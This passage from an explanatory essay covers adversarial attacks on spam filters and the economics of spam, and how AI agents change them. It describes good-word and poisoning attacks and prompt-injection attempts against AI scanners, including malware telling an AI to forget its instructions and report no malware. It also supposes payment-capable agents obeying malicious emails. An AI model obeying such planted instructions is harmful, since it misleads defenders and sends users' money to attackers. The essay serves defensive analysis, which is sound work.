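The filter blocks a message if its total score exceeds a threshold. If half of all mail is spam and a message contains a word 100 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, the odds that the message is spam are 100 to 1. Each added word that is half as common in spam as in legitimate mail halves the odds, so seven such words reduce them to 100 to 128. The spammer can keep the sales pitch unchanged and add a few harmless words at the end.

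In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well adding words to spam gets it past filters. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a *maximum entropy* filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Maximum entropy sets all the weights together, and it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary tests. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

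| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Test messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 | 149 | None |
| Any words that work when tested on the filter | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| The best words found by longer testing | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Adding random dictionary words to messages made them look more like spam, because spammers had already been doing this. Spammers who could test the filter did far better. The more accurate filter was easier for them to beat, because it put very large weights on some words.

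Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining to be an effective remedy. Attacks that used testing got between 63% and nearly 100% of previously blocked spam past the filters. After retraining on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before it. But the test after retraining used the same word lists as the first test, so it shows only that a filter can learn to stop an attack it has been trained on. They "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

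### Spam as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues had already tried to build a filter that anticipates the spammer's next move. They modelled the contest as a game in which each side has costs. In one version, the spammer loses 1 unit for each added word and gains 20 if the message gets through. A sensible spammer adds the fewest words that will work, and gives up if that would take more than about 20.

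The filter can use this reasoning too. When a message looks legitimate, the filter identifies the spam messages a spammer could easily have turned into it. It then adds up how common those originals are to estimate the chance that the message is disguised spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection with 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of them when nobody was attacking, and all 481 when the spammer added words. The filter that anticipated the attack missed 93. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, that filter missed 164 and the standard filter missed 408.

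These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs, and on the spammer not knowing that the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek called such assumptions unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, it never settled. Spammers used the most effective good words until the filter learned to associate them with spam, then moved to others. Once they had dropped the first set, the filter stopped associating those words with spam, and spammers used them again. In every round, though, the filter that anticipated the spammer did better than the standard one.

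### Judging the sender

Because words are easy to change, email providers also judge who is sending the message. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), shared blacklists of senders' addresses pushed spammers into sending through *botnets*, networks of hijacked computers, and content filters pushed them into writing software that makes every message different. Among computers in the Storm botnet that reported sending spam, the researchers found 81% on a single blacklist.

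Providers later added *sender authentication*. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, DKIM adds the domain's cryptographic signature, and DMARC specifies how the receiving server should handle mail that fails these checks. Since February 2024, Gmail has had stricter rules for anyone who sends it 5,000 or more emails a day, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)*. The email company Leave Me Alone reports that Google recommends keeping spam complaints below 0.1% of messages. A spammer who ruins a domain's reputation has to start again with a new domain.

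Like a Content Credential, email authentication identifies the sender without showing that the message is honest. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes three recent attacks that exploited this. In one, a fake warning about a suspended web domain arrived as a notification from Jira, a service that companies use to track support requests. The message carried a valid signature because Jira's owner, Atlassian, had sent it. A fake purchase order came from a business account that an attacker had probably hijacked, and it passed all three checks. A fake notice about a salary change came from an ordinary Outlook account.

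The purchase order and the salary notice each had a Word document attached, with a link to a page outside the email. The harmful material was on that page, so a filter that read only the message would have found little wrong with it.

### How much spam gets through

Răileanu and Luca work for Virus Bulletin, which has tested spam filters since 2009. In May 2026 they sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones through the products they tested. Of the 11 products with published results, eight missed between 0.012% and 0.102% of the spam and blocked none of the legitimate messages. The free version of Rspamd, an open-source filter, missed 32% of the spam and blocked 3.3% of the legitimate messages.

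The published results probably overstate the industry's performance, because companies could keep theirs private and half did. A filter that blocked none of the 1,177 legitimate messages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.25%.

Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. That is about 14 billion a day. If the share blocked were exactly 99.9%, about 14 million a day would still get through. Any such percentage is an estimate, because a provider can count only the missed spam that it later detects or that users report.

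The best filters were already this good ten years ago. Bitdefender's filter caught 99.99% of spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) and 99.98% in the 2026 test. Filters seem to have improved more against phishing. In a 2013 test, more than half of the products missed at least 10% of the messages in a phishing feed, according to Global Security Mag's *Virus Bulletin finds spam filters are blocking less spam* (2013). In 2026, nine of the ten commercial products missed less than 0.5%. The two tests used different products and messages, so this comparison is only approximate.

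Filters need constant work to stay at this level. In the 2013 test, a spam message was almost twice as likely to reach an inbox as in the previous test. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. By late 2024, Google had trained a language model on spam, phishing and malware. The model helped block 20% more spam and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day, according to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024). Providers also remove messages after delivery, which Microsoft (2026) calls an increasingly critical backstop.

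### What an attack has to earn

An attack is worth repeating while *p* × *v* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *v* is what a success is worth and *c* is the cost of an attempt. For ordinary spam, Kanich and colleagues managed to measure *p*. They ran eight of the machines that relayed orders within the Storm botnet, and changed the links in some of its spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammer's site. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days:

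| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy something | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $7.90 per million emails. Spammers who advertised for online pharmacies usually kept about half of each sale, or roughly $4 per million emails here. Hiring someone to send the emails cost a little under $80 per million. At that price the campaign would have lost money, so the researchers suspect that Storm's operators were sending the spam for themselves at a much lower cost. They estimate that the whole botnet could have made pharmacy sales of about $3.5 million a year, though this is very rough because it is based on only 28 orders.

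Judging by these numbers, an imperfect filter seems to be enough if it makes the average message lose money, because a spammer can't recover the loss by sending more. But while each message makes even a tiny profit, the spammer has a reason to send as many as possible.

Defenders can also reduce *v*. For *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed nearly a billion spam links in 2010 and bought medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software from the sites. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A spammer could replace a web domain for under a dollar and rent a thousand hijacked computers for $200 or less, but opening a new merchant account took days or weeks. Over the next four months, many sellers changed banks, but only one new bank appeared in the researchers' purchases.

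A seller who can't collect payment earns nothing, however many emails get through. According to Discover's *How to Stop Spammers*, the researchers suggested that Visa and Mastercard could refuse to settle payments to the banks of known spammers, as they already did for some online gambling. The researchers showed where spammers were vulnerable but did not test whether blocking their payments would work.

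### How AI changes the costs and rewards

The cost of an attempt has two parts. If an attacker spends *F* on finding a message that gets past the filter, sends it to *n* people and pays *d* to deliver each copy, then *c* = *F*/*n* + *d*. The attack pays when

*n* > *F* / (*p* × *v* − *d*).

Suppose a spammer makes a tenth of a cent on each copy of a message after paying for delivery. An attack that costs $100 to develop then has to reach more than 100,000 people to make a profit, so nobody would bother to develop one for a filter that protects a thousand people. If a language model can do the same work for $1, the spammer breaks even at a thousand recipients. Small and unusual filters then lose some of the protection they had because they weren't worth attacking.

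Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could use a language model to write plausible sentences from a list of words that filters associate with legitimate email. Today's models can also test and revise the message, as automated attackers do in recent prompt-injection research.

AI can also raise *v*. Of the 10,522 visits to the copied pharmacy, only 28 led to an attempted purchase. An agent that can make payments might skip the stage where most people lose interest, and a thief can ask it for much more than the price of some pills, as in the web pages that were used to demand $5,000.

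As a made-up example, suppose that 0.1% of malicious emails get past the spam filter, 1% of the inboxes they reach have an agent that can make payments, and 1% of those agents obey the email and send $500. A million emails would earn $50 on average, less than the $80 it cost to send them at 2008 prices. If 10% of inboxes had such an agent, a million emails would earn $500, and the attack would be profitable even though the filter and the agents were no worse than before. A $5 limit on payments without the user's approval would cut the earnings to $5.

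### Filters that work for one reader

Some researchers want filtering to cover much more than email. In *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) argue that social media platforms choose what people see by watching their behaviour, which encourages mass surveillance and gives the platforms too much power. They propose that a language model agent find and select material for each user, following preferences the user states in ordinary words. Someone could ask for local news without crime stories, or for product tests the manufacturer did not pay for.

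A personal agent could also trace claims to their origins, which takes more reading than its user has time for. Lazar and colleagues list prompt injection among the problems developers would have to solve, but the proposal doesn't require an agent that can never be fooled. If today's feeds already reward manipulation, an agent that is sometimes fooled could still be an improvement.

Filters also remove good material by mistake. Dalvi and colleagues treated blocking a legitimate email as 10 to 1,000 times as bad as letting a spam message through. Email users can look for blocked messages in the spam folder, but the user of an agent that reads a hundred articles and summarises five has no such folder unless the developer provides one.

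*How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (Burton et al., 2024) discusses how models could help groups pool what they know but could also make people's thinking more alike. If most personal agents run on the same few models, their users may miss the same things.

### The case that filters only move the contest

Sceptics can argue that a filter only changes whom the manipulator writes for, without stopping the manipulation. The argument assumes that attackers can test their messages against the filter, that adapting takes little effort, that a message that works once will work on everyone who shares the filter, and that the filter itself becomes a target.

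Testing is easy on a public email service, because anyone can open an account, send messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek considered making the filter give random wrong answers to confuse these tests, but an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. They also showed that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about some simple filters to attack them without fully knowing how they work.

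An attacker's test results may not carry over to a filter that has learned from one person's mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposal to ignore common words and rely more on words in a person's vocabulary that an attacker is unlikely to guess. A personal agent that knows whom its user deals with could apply the same idea. An attacker would then have to test on the victim's own agent, usually without seeing the result. This protection fails if the attacker has broken into a colleague's account and can read the correspondence.

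Attackers can adapt to new detection methods within weeks. Researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts from 27 sellers and used them to help Twitter detect and suspend similar accounts. Immediately afterwards, 90% of the new accounts they bought were suspended on arrival. Two weeks later, the figure was 50%.

However, changing the wording of a message is much easier than changing what the attack needs to work. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product. A phishing email still has to send its victim somewhere, a shop still has to collect the money, and the Brackwell's seller still can't sign as a known laboratory. A filter that checks links, payments and signatures is therefore harder to adapt to than one that judges only the text.

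### One filter, many users

An attack on a spam filter is more valuable when the filter protects more accounts. Lowd and Meek estimated that a spammer could reasonably send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*.

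Defenders benefit from sharing too, because one user's report can protect everyone else. If an attack reaches a million inboxes an hour and the provider blocks it after two hours, two million people receive it. The attack may continue for days if a thousand separate companies each have to discover it themselves. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) points out that a single attack is less likely to work against many different filters. It is probably safest to share reports of attacks widely while using several kinds of filter.

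Shared reports do little against an attack aimed at one person, because nobody else receives the message. They also protect agents less well than people. Most people take hours to open an email, so a provider can often remove it first. An agent may read the message and send money within seconds, and deleting the email afterwards does not reverse the payment.

### Attacks on the filter itself

If spammers fill their messages with ordinary words, a filter that learns from incoming mail may begin to treat those words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail. In experiments on SpamBayes, an open-source filter, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make it unusable. Attackers have also tried to corrupt blacklists. Levchenko and colleagues found that the Rustock botnet had put millions of meaningless domain names into its spam, which would fill any blacklist compiled from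 it with useless entries.

Attackers can also give instructions to filters based on language models. In June 2025 the security company Check Point described malware containing a message that told any AI system examining it to forget its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message failed against the two OpenAI models that Check Point tried, and much of the malware did not work either, so the malware was probably an experiment.

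In August 2025 a security researcher who publishes as Anurag described a phishing email that imitated a Gmail password warning. A part of the message that the recipient would not normally see contained long instructions, apparently meant to distract an AI scanner with irrelevant reasoning. Nobody has shown that it fooled a scanner.

These attempts can backfire, because a legitimate email is unlikely to contain instructions to a security scanner. An ordinary program can search for such text and treat it as a sign of an attack, at least until attackers find less obvious wording. Designers can also limit the damage by allowing the model to raise a message's suspicion score but not lower it. If an attacker fooled the model, the message would still have to pass the blacklist, authentication checks and attachment scan.

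Attackers may not need to address the scanner. As Răileanu and Luca describe them, none of their three examples from 2026 contained instructions to an AI system. The attackers relied on trusted services and moved the harmful material out of the email.

### Displacement, containment or an end

A filter can change the contest in three ways, but the sceptics' argument supports only the first. In *displacement*, attackers move to another method or target and do about as much harm as before. In *containment*, the harm falls but stays low only while defenders keep working. The contest *ends* if the attack would no longer be worthwhile even if defenders did nothing more.

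Parameterised queries have nearly ended SQL injection in software that always uses them. Filters have not come as close to ending spam, since Gmail still blocks about 14 billion messages a day. Bulk spam is better described as contained, because the best filters have stopped nearly all of it for at least a decade, though spammers keep adapting and providers keep spending money.

Phishing through Jira and hijacked business accounts looks more like displacement. Catch rates don't show how much displacement there is, because they measure the share of messages stopped rather than the losses prevented. A filter that stops a thousand advertisements for pills but misses one fake invoice has caught 99.9% of the spam, yet that invoice may account for all of the harm.

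AI filters could probably contain crude, widely copied attacks in a similar way. They will have more trouble with a skilled attacker who wants to control one valuable agent, because a large reward can justify a lot of testing. Against such an attacker, limits on what the agent can spend or disclose matter more than a slightly better filter.

Persuasion may be harder to contain than spam. Email filters improve because people recognise spam and report it, which gives the provider new examples to learn from. Someone whose assistant recommends the Brackwell dehumidifier has no obvious reason to complain, because the machine works, the answer sounds reasonable, and the buyer never learns that a better machine was left out. Without reports, the filter's developer may not know that it has failed. Someone would have to look for these failures deliberately, for example by planting test pages and checking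 what the assistant recommends.
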